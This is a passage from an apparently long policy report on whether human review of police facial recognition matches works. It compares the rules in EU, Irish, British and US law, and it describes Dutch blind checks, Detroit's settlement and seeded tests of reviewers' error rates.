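The duty falls on the supplier, although many causes of automation bias are outside its control. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the bias depends on the person and the organisation as well as the design of the system. A supplier can hide the similarity score until the reviewer has answered, but the police decide how many searches a reviewer handles in a shift and whether anyone reports mistakes back. Article 26 requires police to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. No matching provision makes police responsible for those people's awareness of the bias.

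Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcement to be difficult because proving that a person deferred too much often requires knowing the right answer. That is easier to establish in face matching than in many other fields the Act covers, since a suspect either is or isn't the person in the picture and police sometimes find out which. A regulator could test reviewers with pictures of people whose identities it already knows. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which might at least lead suppliers to run such tests.

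Article 14 also contains a stricter rule for biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The checks don't necessarily have to be blind, and the Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. But both must agree, which would rule out the arrangement in the London trials that let an officer in the street stop someone whose match the control room had rejected.

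The two-person rule applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national lawmakers decide in law that it would be disproportionate there. Governments can therefore drop the extra check for people who can arrest someone, while a private company using the same kind of system would have to keep it.

### Retrospective searches under Article 26(10)

Article 26(10) of the AI Act covers retrospective identification by police. When police search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must get authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They can ask beforehand or within 48 hours. They must also record each use in the police file and report on their use every year.

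A large exception lets police make the initial identification of a potential suspect without authorisation, if they base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Searching for the name of a burglar caught on CCTV would often qualify. Police therefore need a judge's authorisation when they already have a suspect and want to find him in other footage, but not for the kind of search behind most of the wrongful arrests in this report.

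Whether or not police need authorisation, they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system. The wording supports two readings. One is that a human must make the decision, which is roughly how McLaughlin summarises the rule. That would add little to the Law Enforcement Directive. The other is that police need evidence besides the match before they arrest someone. In ordinary English, an officer who personally decides on an arrest with no reason except the match has still based the decision solely on the output. This second reading would protect suspects far more, but it would matter whether an officer's own comparison of the faces counted as evidence.

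Police will not have to follow most of these rules until 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them for biometric systems, The National Law Review reported that month. The Act's separate restrictions on live recognition by police have applied since February 2025, and they include the same ban on adverse decisions based solely on the system's output.

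### What Ireland enacted

Ireland's government repeated Drew Harris's promise when it approved a bill on facial recognition in December 2025. In *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government approval to publish legislation*, the Department of Justice, Home Affairs and Migration said there would be "human intervention by a trained Garda member" and no automated decision-making based on the results. President Catherine Connolly signed the bill into law on 16 July 2026, according to the President of Ireland's *Connolly signs the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2026). The law takes effect only on dates that the justice minister sets by order.

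The human check in the Oireachtas's *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* is less specific than the promise. The Garda may not use a result until "a member of Garda personnel" has reviewed it and found it sufficiently reliable. Garda personnel include civilian staff, and the provision does not mention training. McLaughlin, a parliamentary researcher who analysed the bill, notes that it does not define "sufficient reliability" or list criteria for it. The reviewer can also be working on the investigation, whereas the 2023 law that the Act amends provides for an independent member to approve the use of number-plate recognition.

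The Oireachtas Joint Committee on Justice had wanted people from outside the investigation to do the processing, with periodic blind review, but the Act requires neither. A code of practice could still add both, along with the missing training. The Garda Commissioner has to draft the code, assess its effect on human rights, consult the data protection and human rights bodies among others, and invite public comments. Both houses of parliament must then approve it.

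McLaughlin cites research in which explanations of an AI system's output increased blind trust in it. A reviewer judging reliability may therefore find a wrong link more convincing when given more detail about why the software linked two faces.

The Act also requires the Commissioner to keep a written list of every use and the circumstances that led to it. Unless the code requires it, the list need not include the reviewer's name or reasons, so it may not show that decisions come from identifiable personnel. If a search does not recognise anyone, the Garda must delete the results immediately. Deletion protects the privacy of people in the footage, but it could remove evidence useful to the defence, such as the results of a search that failed to find the suspect, although the list would still show that someone had run the search.

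Falsifying, concealing or destroying results without lawful authority is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A High Court judge will monitor how the Garda uses the technology and can inspect its records. The criminal penalty and the judge's oversight could both deter an officer from hiding a result, but neither tests how well reviewers compare faces.

### "Analysis" and "identification"

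The Act allows "biometric analysis" and excludes "biometric identification". Analysis means automatically recognising and categorising people's features in material that gardaí obtained during an investigation. Gardaí can use it on people in general, or to find where one particular person appears, whether or not they know who that person is. Identification means trying to establish who someone is by comparing their biometric data with "a database of one or more named individuals".

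Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, told the upper house that the new term sidesteps the judicial approval and other safeguards that EU law requires for identification, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. Jim O'Callaghan, the justice minister, replied that analysis filters material to speed up an investigation, while identification involves checking a database.

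Róisín Costello and Olga Cronin object in *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights* that the AI Act's definition of identification also refers to a database but does not require the people in it to be named. They add that the European Commission's draft guidelines support the broader definition. Costello is a barrister and law lecturer, and Cronin works for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which has long opposed the policy.

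The Gist's *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement*, a hostile but detailed newsletter article, quotes O'Callaghan telling senators that the Irish distinction would hold "Irrespective of what the AI Act says". But he also said, correctly, that the AI Act is directly effective whatever the Irish parliament does. An EU regulation overrides conflicting national law, so an Irish definition cannot exempt the Garda from any part of the AI Act that binds Ireland.

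The distinction makes sense when gardaí don't know who they are looking for. If they find every appearance of an unknown man in a red jacket across 500 hours of footage, they have traced his movements but still don't know his name. The distinction is less clear when they already have a photograph of a named suspect. Searching the footage for him is analysis under the Act, but if the software finds him at the scene, it has identified a previously unknown figure. The file containing his photograph could itself be a database of "one or more named individuals". The human reviewer must decide, as in a database search, whether two similar faces belong to the same man.

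The Oireachtas also loosened the wording on searches for people already identified. The published bill covered these searches "for the purpose of localising" the person, meaning finding where they are. The final Act covers them "including for the purpose of localising" the person, so gardaí may also search for other purposes.

Critics may be overstating what the AI Act would require, even if analysis does count as identification. The Gist quotes the duty to seek authorisation under Article 26(10) but leaves out the exception for the initial identification of a suspect. According to the Act's preamble, Ireland's special position in EU justice policy also means that Article 26(10) does not bind it in police work where the EU's underlying rules on police cooperation do not. That may take many purely Irish investigations outside the authorisation rule. Neither O'Callaghan nor his critics raise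 this point in the exchanges that Biometric Update and The Gist report. Article 14 has no such exemption, so its human oversight duties should still apply in Ireland from December 2027.

Late in the process, the government added cooperation with police forces abroad as a further purpose. Gardaí may normally use analysis only for offences that carry at least five years in prison, for state security and for missing people, but this addition covers any criminal offence. The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* argues that foreign forces could avoid their own courts by sending footage to Ireland. This practice is possible but undocumented, and it would work only if Irish analysis does fall outside the EU safeguards.

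Ireland has not yet passed the law that would let gardaí search a database for a name. In December 2025, the government approved the drafting of a separate scheme for both retrospective and live identification, giving the example of comparing a face with stored pictures of people who have committed crimes. McLaughlin notes that Prüm II, an EU regulation on police data exchange, requires Ireland to set up such a database. The Act's single-reviewer check was written for sorting footage, and it would be much harder to do reliably with the look-alikes that a large gallery produces.

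### What the British courts decided, and what nobody asked them

Courts in England and Wales have decided two challenges to live facial recognition, and in both the judges were more concerned about officers having too much freedom than too little. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Edward Bridges against South Wales Police because the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

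The court also considered the human check as part of a discrimination claim. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. It relied partly on an officer's review of each match before anyone acted. The court rejected this argument because British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies may discriminate, and a later check by an officer does not replace that inquiry. The judges added that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify others.

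After *Bridges*, police cannot use the human check as an excuse for not testing the software. This is directly relevant to the Home Office's reply that trained staff catch the Cognitec algorithm's errors. The court did not decide how accurate the human check has to be, or require police to test that check.

In *Thompson and Carlo* (2026), Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. Officers had stopped Thompson after a false alert, and Carlo is the director of Big Brother Watch. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, the question was again whether officers had too much discretion. This time the policy set out who could go on a watchlist and why and where police could use the cameras, and it required officers to consider proportionality before each deployment. The court accepted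 "operational experience" as one of the criteria because, in context, it meant evidence-based judgement rather than a hunch.

The ruling is narrower than supporters of the technology sometimes suggest. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they raised concerns about discrimination but did not bring a claim on it. The judges declined to consider future uses. Because they were reviewing the terms of the policy, they did not need to decide how often officers reject wrong alerts. Neither judgment covers retrospective searches, which British police run far more often than live deployments.

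The government plans to replace what it calls a patchwork of rules. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the law will give police specific powers and obligations, and that the watchdog will monitor compliance and enforce standards. Biometric Update reports that the watchdog will be able to pause deployments, and that police will need independent evidence that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. This requirement would write part of *Bridges* into statute. Testing only the software would not show how well officers correct it.

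### The American rule about evidence

Under American law, whether an arrest is lawful depends mostly on what the officer knew, and less on how much of the decision was automated. Police need probable cause, which comes from facts about the suspect. An officer can study a match for an hour, decide for himself that it is right, and still lack grounds for an arrest.

Most rules against relying on a match alone are department policies, which a force can change and a suspect often cannot enforce. A few states have written such rules into law. Washington state's 2020 law bars police from using a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects, by trained people with authority to change them. Maryland's 2024 law bars police from using a result as the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification,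 and requires additional, independently obtained evidence.

These rules would have prevented an arrest based only on a face search and a detective's glance at two photographs, as long as courts did not count the glance as evidence. They are less effective when police find a suspect through a face search and a witness then picks that person from a line-up. A court may accept the witness's choice as independent evidence because police obtained it separately from the search result, even though the same resemblance may have led both the software and the witness to the suspect.

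American courts have had few chances to settle this question. A 2026 article in the *Denver Law Review*, quoted by The Gist, found that appellate courts had examined facial recognition in only three decisions in 24 years, and that none of the three evaluated its reliability. There are so few decisions partly because many defendants never learn that police ran a search.

### How the rules fit the three meanings of the promise

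The promise that a human makes every decision can mean that a named officer decides, that the officer judges independently of the software, or that the police have evidence independent of the match. The table shows how far each rule would hold police to each meaning.

| Rule | A named officer decides | The officer judges independently | There is independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Some human involvement, unless a law allows otherwise | Only as far as courts reject token reviews | Not required |
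| SCHUFA, if it reached police | A formal final step is not enough | Closest, because strong reliance on the score counts against police | Not required |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Involvement must be "meaningful", but can sometimes come afterwards | Depends on what "meaningful" means | Not required |
| British arrest law | Yes, the arresting officer must personally suspect | Not required | Grounds must be reasonable, but can include the match |
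| AI Act, Article 14 | Competent people must oversee the system | Awareness of bias, and two separate checks unless the law waives them | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Yes | Not required | Only on the stricter reading of "solely" |
| Irish Act of 2026 | One member of Garda personnel reviews the result | Result must be "sufficiently" reliable, which is undefined | Not required |
| Washington and Maryland laws | Washington requires a trained reviewer | Not directly | Yes, though a line-up may be enough |

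The European rules are strongest on requiring a person in the process, while the two American laws are strongest on requiring something besides the match. All the rules are vaguest about independent judgement, which is also the part of the promise that an officer's signature does least to prove. None of the rules in the table limits the share of wrong candidates that a reviewer may accept, or expressly requires police to find out what share reviewers do accept.

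## Procedures meant to make the human check real, and how to test them

Even if no law requires it, a police force can measure how many wrong candidates its reviewers accept and change how reviewers and detectives work so that fewer wrong names get through. Nobody appears to have run a proper trial of these changes in a police station. The evidence comes from laboratory studies, fingerprint examiners, and police in the Netherlands and Detroit, who have gone further than most forces.

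### Hiding scores and shuffling the list

The easiest change is to show reviewers the faces without the software's scores or verdict. If police reviewers respond as Howard and colleagues' volunteers did, hiding the software's "match" verdicts would cut the number of look-alikes they accept by about a quarter.

Hiding the scores deprives reviewers of real information. A force could let reviewers see the score after they have answered, but Hua and colleagues' participants often abandoned their own answer at that point, whether or not the system was right. It would be safer to lock the first answer and send any disagreement with the software to another reviewer. Even then, reviewers know that the software chose every face on the list, so hiding the scores removes only part of the software's influence.

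Shuffling the candidates addresses a different habit, favouring whoever is listed first. The fingerprint examiners Itiel Dror studied favoured the print at the top of the list, and people reviewing faces may do the same. Shuffling doesn't stop this, but it makes the favoured face a random one instead of the software's first choice. It also lets the force measure the habit without knowing who any of the culprits were. On shuffled lists of ten, about 10% of the chosen candidates should come from first place. If 25% do, reviewers are paying too little attention to the rest of the list.

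Reviewers of a shuffled list have to look at every face on it, which is reasonable for ten faces but unworkable for the 243 that each program returned in the Williams case.

### Blind checks in the Netherlands

The Dutch national police (Politie) send face searches to a central unit of experts, who use a system called CATCH. Under the procedure described in Politie's technical guide, *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (2024), an expert first decides whether the probe image is good enough to use. In 2023, the experts rejected 660 of the 1,693 images that Dutch investigators submitted, or 39%, according to Politie's *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*.

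After the search, the expert sees the candidates' faces with reference numbers, but no names, birth dates or arrest records. If the expert recognises nobody, a second expert repeats the procedure without using the first one's work. If the expert finds a possible match, two other experts independently compare the pair feature by feature, record their findings on a form and give reasons for their conclusions. *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, adds that the experts do not know which case they are working on, who the other expert is or what that expert concluded.

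When the two experts disagree, the police generally record the more cautious conclusion. If one finds "indications" that the pictures show the same person and the other finds "many indications", they record "indications". If one finds indications of a match and the other can't decide, the result is inconclusive. If their answers are far apart, a manager checks whether somebody broke the procedure. If so, two new experts start again. Detectives can use the final result as a lead but not as direct evidence.

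A wrong candidate therefore has to get past three experts. Suppose each of them accepts 20% of wrong candidates. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.8% would get past all three. But some look-alikes fool almost everybody. If one wrong candidate in ten is a near-double whom each expert accepts 80% of the time, and the average for all wrong candidates is still 20%, about 5% get past all three, which is still far fewer than the 20% that get past a single expert. The police also lose some correct matches this way. If each expert accepts 90% of the right people, and their mistakes are again independent, all three accept only 73%.

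The experts may not know that software proposed a match, because they also compare pairs that come from tips or from colleagues who think they know the suspect. But they can probably guess that somebody saw a resemblance and that the pair wasn't chosen at random. The form also lets them mark a difference as "explainable". They need that option because age and lighting change how a face looks, but a biased expert could use it to dismiss a real difference, such as in the shape of the nose. The police could check how often experts had used it in matches that later proved wrong.

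The Dutch figures do not include an error rate. Experts recognised someone in 21% of suitable Dutch images in 2022 and 41% in 2023, and Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten* later put the figure at 56%. Better software, better pictures or more lenient experts could each have raised it. In 2023, experts recognised someone in only eight of 139 suitable images from foreign police (6%), most likely because foreign suspects are less often among the 868,900 people in the Dutch gallery. The match rate can therefore vary widely without any change in how well people compare faces.

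### Specialists, and how many searches they can handle

The Dutch police test applicants' natural ability to compare images and hire only those with enough of it. New experts work under supervision until they have shown they can do the job. These steps address poor face matching more than automation bias, since experts can also be swayed by the software. In White and colleagues' study, facial examiners were clearly more accurate than passport officers, so staff selection is one of the better-supported remedies.

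The Dutch unit received 1,853 images in 2023, including foreign requests. British police make more than 300,000 requests a year, over 160 times as many, and could not find enough specialists for three to examine each one. They could instead reserve specialists for candidates whom a reviewer wants to pass to an investigator.

The amount of work this would take depends on the match threshold, which British police raised in 2024. At the match rates they recorded before and after the change, 168,000 of 300,000 searches a year would return someone to compare at the lower threshold, and 42,000 would at the higher one. A lower threshold produces more leads but leaves experts less time for each.

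### Holding back the name

A detective who has a suspect's name, address and criminal record may read the rest of the file with that person in mind. To prevent this, a force can withhold the name until reviewers have written up their comparison. In the Dutch system, only the experts have access to CATCH, and detectives receive a conclusion at the end.

Before opening the result, the detective could also be asked to write a description of the offender from the evidence already in the file, including apparent age, build and any marks. The detective would also list what would rule somebody out. This addresses the mistake in the Brandon Mayfield case, in which examiners began to see details of Mayfield's fingerprint in the blurred print from Madrid. The description would also help officers making an arrest. If those who went to arrest Porcha Woodruff had carried a written description of the carjacker,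 they would have had to reconcile it with her being eight months pregnant.

The evidence for giving detectives the name late is indirect. Irrelevant biographies changed whom people accused in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, but none of the experiments described earlier tested detectives who received the name late. The step would take minutes in most cases, and a force could allow and record exceptions for emergencies such as kidnappings. The step can't work for live alerts, because the officer has to look for the person straight away.

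### Evidence before a line-up: the Detroit settlement

All these procedures improve the comparison of faces, but some look-alikes will still get past careful experts. The remaining protection is to require other evidence before police act. Detroit has the most detailed rules on this of any force discussed here. They came out of Robert Williams's lawsuit, whose settlement a federal judge approved in June 2024. The full terms, including the new police directives, are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The court can enforce the terms for four years, during which the police may not propose weaker rules.

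Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm there is reliable evidence, independent of the face search, that the suspect committed the crime. Before an arrest or a warrant request, police need independent evidence beyond the search and the line-up. The investigator records this evidence on a form with boxes for items such as a DNA match, a fingerprint match or phone records, and two commanding officers must approve the step in writing.

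The rules for line-ups are also stricter:

- Only someone who saw the offender in person can be the witness. This would have ruled out the contractor who picked Williams after watching a video.
- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time.
- Police may not use the photograph that the search returned, or tell the witness that facial recognition played a part.
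- The witness records how confident he or she is, and police record the procedure on video where possible.

The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a line-up that follows directly from a face search "rigged", because a computer has already chosen someone who looks like the offender. Using a different photograph of the suspect does little to fix this, because his face is the same. Detroit also tells officers to avoid fillers who are nearly indistinguishable from the suspect. This is normally sensible, but after a face search it may leave the suspect as the only close look-alike.

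Most of the strength of the case comes from the other evidence that police must find before the line-up. Suppose that evidence raises the chance that the suspect is guilty to 80%. With the look-alike figures used earlier, a witness picking the suspect would raise it only to 83%.

The rules also limit searches to cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or serious home invasion, and examiners must reject unsuitable pictures. The report to the detective must show the probe before and after editing and state how many other pictures of the candidate are in the database. If the database has six pictures of a man and the search returned only one, that is a reason to doubt the match. The report must accompany any warrant request and go to the prosecutor if anyone is charged. In several of the cases described earlier, police told the judge little or nothing about the search.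 An officer who breaks the facial recognition rules can lose his job.

The order of the steps is the most important change, because Detroit already had warnings and approvals. Under its 2019 policy, a match was only a lead, which analysts had to verify and a supervisor had to approve, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The department told Michigan Public that the policy it adopted after Williams's arrest included three independent sign-offs. Police still arrested Woodruff in 2023, which shows that approvals help little when everyone is approving the same resemblance. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning not to rely on the match alone, according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland.

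The new rules still depend on what a supervisor accepts as independent evidence. The directive's examples include eyewitness testimony, and the form has a box for witness statements. A hurried supervisor might tick that box for a statement from someone like Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer, who based his identification on the same video everyone else used.

### Fewer searches in Detroit

Detroit's police now rarely use facial recognition. The annual totals in this table come from BridgeDetroit and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The possible matches for 2023 and 2024 come from Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), which counts 102 searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024.

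| Year | Searches | Searches with a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% |
| 2021 | 136 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 100 | 40, or 39% |
| 2024 | 28 | 15, or 56% |
| 2025 | 9 | 1, or 11% |

The department says the stricter policy led to the fall, but it was probably not the only cause. The police chief had already announced new rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Detroit also runs searches through the state police, but says its reports include those searches.

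The fall in searches protects people because fewer innocent people end up on candidate lists, but it is weak evidence that detectives' judgement has improved. Police ran 351 searches across 2020, 2021 and 2023, and one of them led to a known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would produce about 0.1 known wrongful arrests. Detroit would therefore probably have none in those two years even if its detectives were as careless as before.

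The single lead in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because nine searches are too few to show why there was only one. Examiners may have become stricter. But if detectives now search only as a last resort, as one of the city's police commissioners wants, their cases will be harder, perhaps with worse pictures or with culprits who are not in the database.

It isn't clear why detectives stopped asking for searches. They may have valued a match mainly as a quick route to a line-up, and lost interest when that route closed. Or the forms and the threat of dismissal may have deterred them from searches that would have solved serious crimes. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on arrests or convictions that followed a search, so it can't say how many crimes have gone unsolved because detectives stopped asking. Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition*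 (2025) counts requests, crimes, leads and breaches of policy. It recorded no breaches in 2025 up to mid-September, though a reviewer can identify the wrong person without breaking any rules.

### Why a high rate of agreement proves little

A force that wants to test its reviewers might start by counting how often they agree with the software. Suppose they accept 98% of the candidates it proposes. If 2% of the candidates are wrong, the reviewers may have caught every mistake, but if 20% are wrong, they have accepted most of the mistakes. The table shows the best possible result for reviewers who accept 980 of 1,000 candidates.

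| Share of candidates who are wrong | Wrong candidates | Most that reviewers can have rejected | Smallest share of wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 90% |

Even the top row does not prove that reviewers are good, because all 20 people they rejected could have been correct matches. In real searches, police often don't know how many candidates are wrong, so they can't use the rate of agreement to work out which row applies to them.

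### How to run a seeded test

A seeded test solves this because the organisers know the right answers. A force could run one like this:

1. Collect probe images of people whose identity is certain, such as volunteers filmed on ordinary security cameras.
2. Remove all pictures of those people from a copy of the gallery and run the searches. Everyone the software returns is then wrong.
3. Mix these candidate lists into the reviewers' normal work without marking them, along with some that do contain the right person. Otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everybody.
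4. Count the wrong candidates whom reviewers accept, and stop those names before they reach an investigator.

If reviewers accept none of 300 wrong candidates, their true error rate is probably not zero, but it is unlikely to be much above 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of no mistakes in 300 attempts is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The general formula, when reviewers make no mistakes in n attempts, is:

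95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 30 candidates, a perfect score rules out only error rates above about 10%. If ten reviewers share the 300 candidates equally, the force learns a lot about the team but can't rule out a 10% error rate for any one reviewer. Individual error rates matter because passport officers' scores varied widely in White and colleagues' study. To find out whether reviewers are equally good with Black and white faces, a force needs about 300 wrong candidates from each group.

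If one in ten of Britain's 300,000 annual searches returned a single candidate who was the wrong person, reviewers who wrongly accepted just 1% of those candidates would still send 300 innocent people's names to investigators each year.

The bound also means little if the test is easier than the job. A tester can match the difficulty of real searches by sorting wrong pairs into bands by difficulty, as Edakoth and colleagues did. Volunteers scored lower on the hardest band (a d′ of 1.24) than on a standard face-matching test (1.64 to 1.75) whose makers had selected pairs using human judgement as well as software. A force should therefore generate its wrong candidates by running its own software on a gallery of realistic size. Edakoth and colleagues add that the international standards for testing biometric systems focus on the algorithm and do not cover the people who review its results.

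The force could measure automation bias directly by showing the similarity score on a random half of the seeded lists and hiding it on the rest. If reviewers accept more wrong candidates when they can see the score, the score is misleading them. The force could test shuffling the same way.

### Removing the match from the file

Seeded tests measure how well reviewers perform, but not what detectives do once they have a name. To check that, a force can take the file on each arrest that followed a facial recognition search, remove the match and everything that depends on the resemblance, and see what evidence still links the person to the crime.

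Deciding what to remove is the difficult part. If a match leads police to a man's flat and they find the stolen watches, the watches stay in the file, because they would incriminate him even if he looked nothing like the thief. A line-up pick and an officer's opinion that the faces match are removed, because both depend on his resemblance to the thief. The table applies the test to the published accounts of four cases described earlier.

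| Person | Removed with the match | Still links the person to the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | The contractor's choice in the line-up | Nothing |
| Porcha Woodruff | The witness's choice in the line-up | Nothing |
| Alonzo Sawyer | The probation officer's identification from video | Nothing, and the victim had said it was not him |
| Andres Rafael Viola | Nothing else | Images on his devices |

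The test would also have helped Jason Vernau. The software had identified him correctly, but nothing besides the match connected him to the fraudulent cheque.

An auditor should count only evidence police had before the arrest. The test can't show that the remaining evidence is strong, or that a reviewer judged the faces independently. But it needs no special equipment, and a force that makes few arrests from face searches could apply it to all of them.

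Detroit agreed to do almost the same thing. Under the settlement, auditors had to examine every arrest or warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and record any independent evidence. If there was none, the police had to tell the prosecutor. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had completed the audit but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. We would learn more about Detroit's detectives from those findings than from the fall in searches.

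### Whether police should have to prove it first

At present, these tests would be voluntary, and most would take place after a force had started using the software. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments should test human oversight before they adopt an algorithm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight, and says most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring a human to check each decision therefore fails to help and also does harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff.

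The British response to the Cognitec findings was to point to trained reviewers without publishing their accuracy, which fits this description quite well. An "identifiable and accountable" officer may similarly be blamed for a mistake that began with a threshold somebody else chose.

If Green's claim about people's abilities means that their checks are useless, it is too strong for face matching. Even Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers rejected most of the software's mistakes. But his proposal does not depend on that claim. He wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

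Detroit shows why evidence that the human check works matters as much as approval of the policy. The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved a facial recognition policy in 2019, after police had used the software for nearly two years without one. As far as published accounts show, the board had no results from seeded tests or anything similar. Police later arrested Woodruff under the rules it had approved.

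Police can't fully know how officers will perform with a system they do not yet have, but they could run seeded tests on volunteers' pictures before the first real search. Ireland is well placed to do this because its police do not yet have the power to identify a face by searching a database. Deciding how accurate officers must be is harder, since police rarely have error rates for the methods that face searches replace.

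### When staff did catch the errors

The best reply to Green comes from child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. A computer gives most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. In some of the most serious cases, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

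After introducing the tool, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong information into some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Full automation would have acted on all the mistakes. The errors were often small, but the evidence comes from employees handling real cases.

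A face reviewer is in a worse position than the hotline staff, who had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. That information could help them notice an odd score, and some of the errors arose because the computer had wrongly counted items in those records as zero. A face reviewer usually has only the two pictures that the software compared, and the people it wrongly matches really do look alike.

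The type of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where people could in principle know the right answer. When people predict the future, researchers more often find that people ignore good advice after seeing the computer make a mistake. Matching a face is closer to diagnosis, so there is more reason to worry about excessive trust among police than at the hotline.

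Detectives have more in common with the hotline staff than reviewers do, because they can call an employer, check a phone's location or ask a witness about a tattoo. The Allegheny study therefore supports a human check by someone who has other information and time to use it, which is what Detroit's evidence rule tries to guarantee. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. That lends some support to the police promise to name an officer for each decision, provided the officer finds out when a decision was wrong.

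British police will soon be able to repeat the Allegheny method, but only if forces have kept their old candidate lists. When Idemia's algorithm replaces Cognitec's, they could rerun old searches and look for candidates whom the old software ranked highly and the new software rejects. Many of those candidates will have been wrong, and police could check the files to see how often reviewers accepted them.
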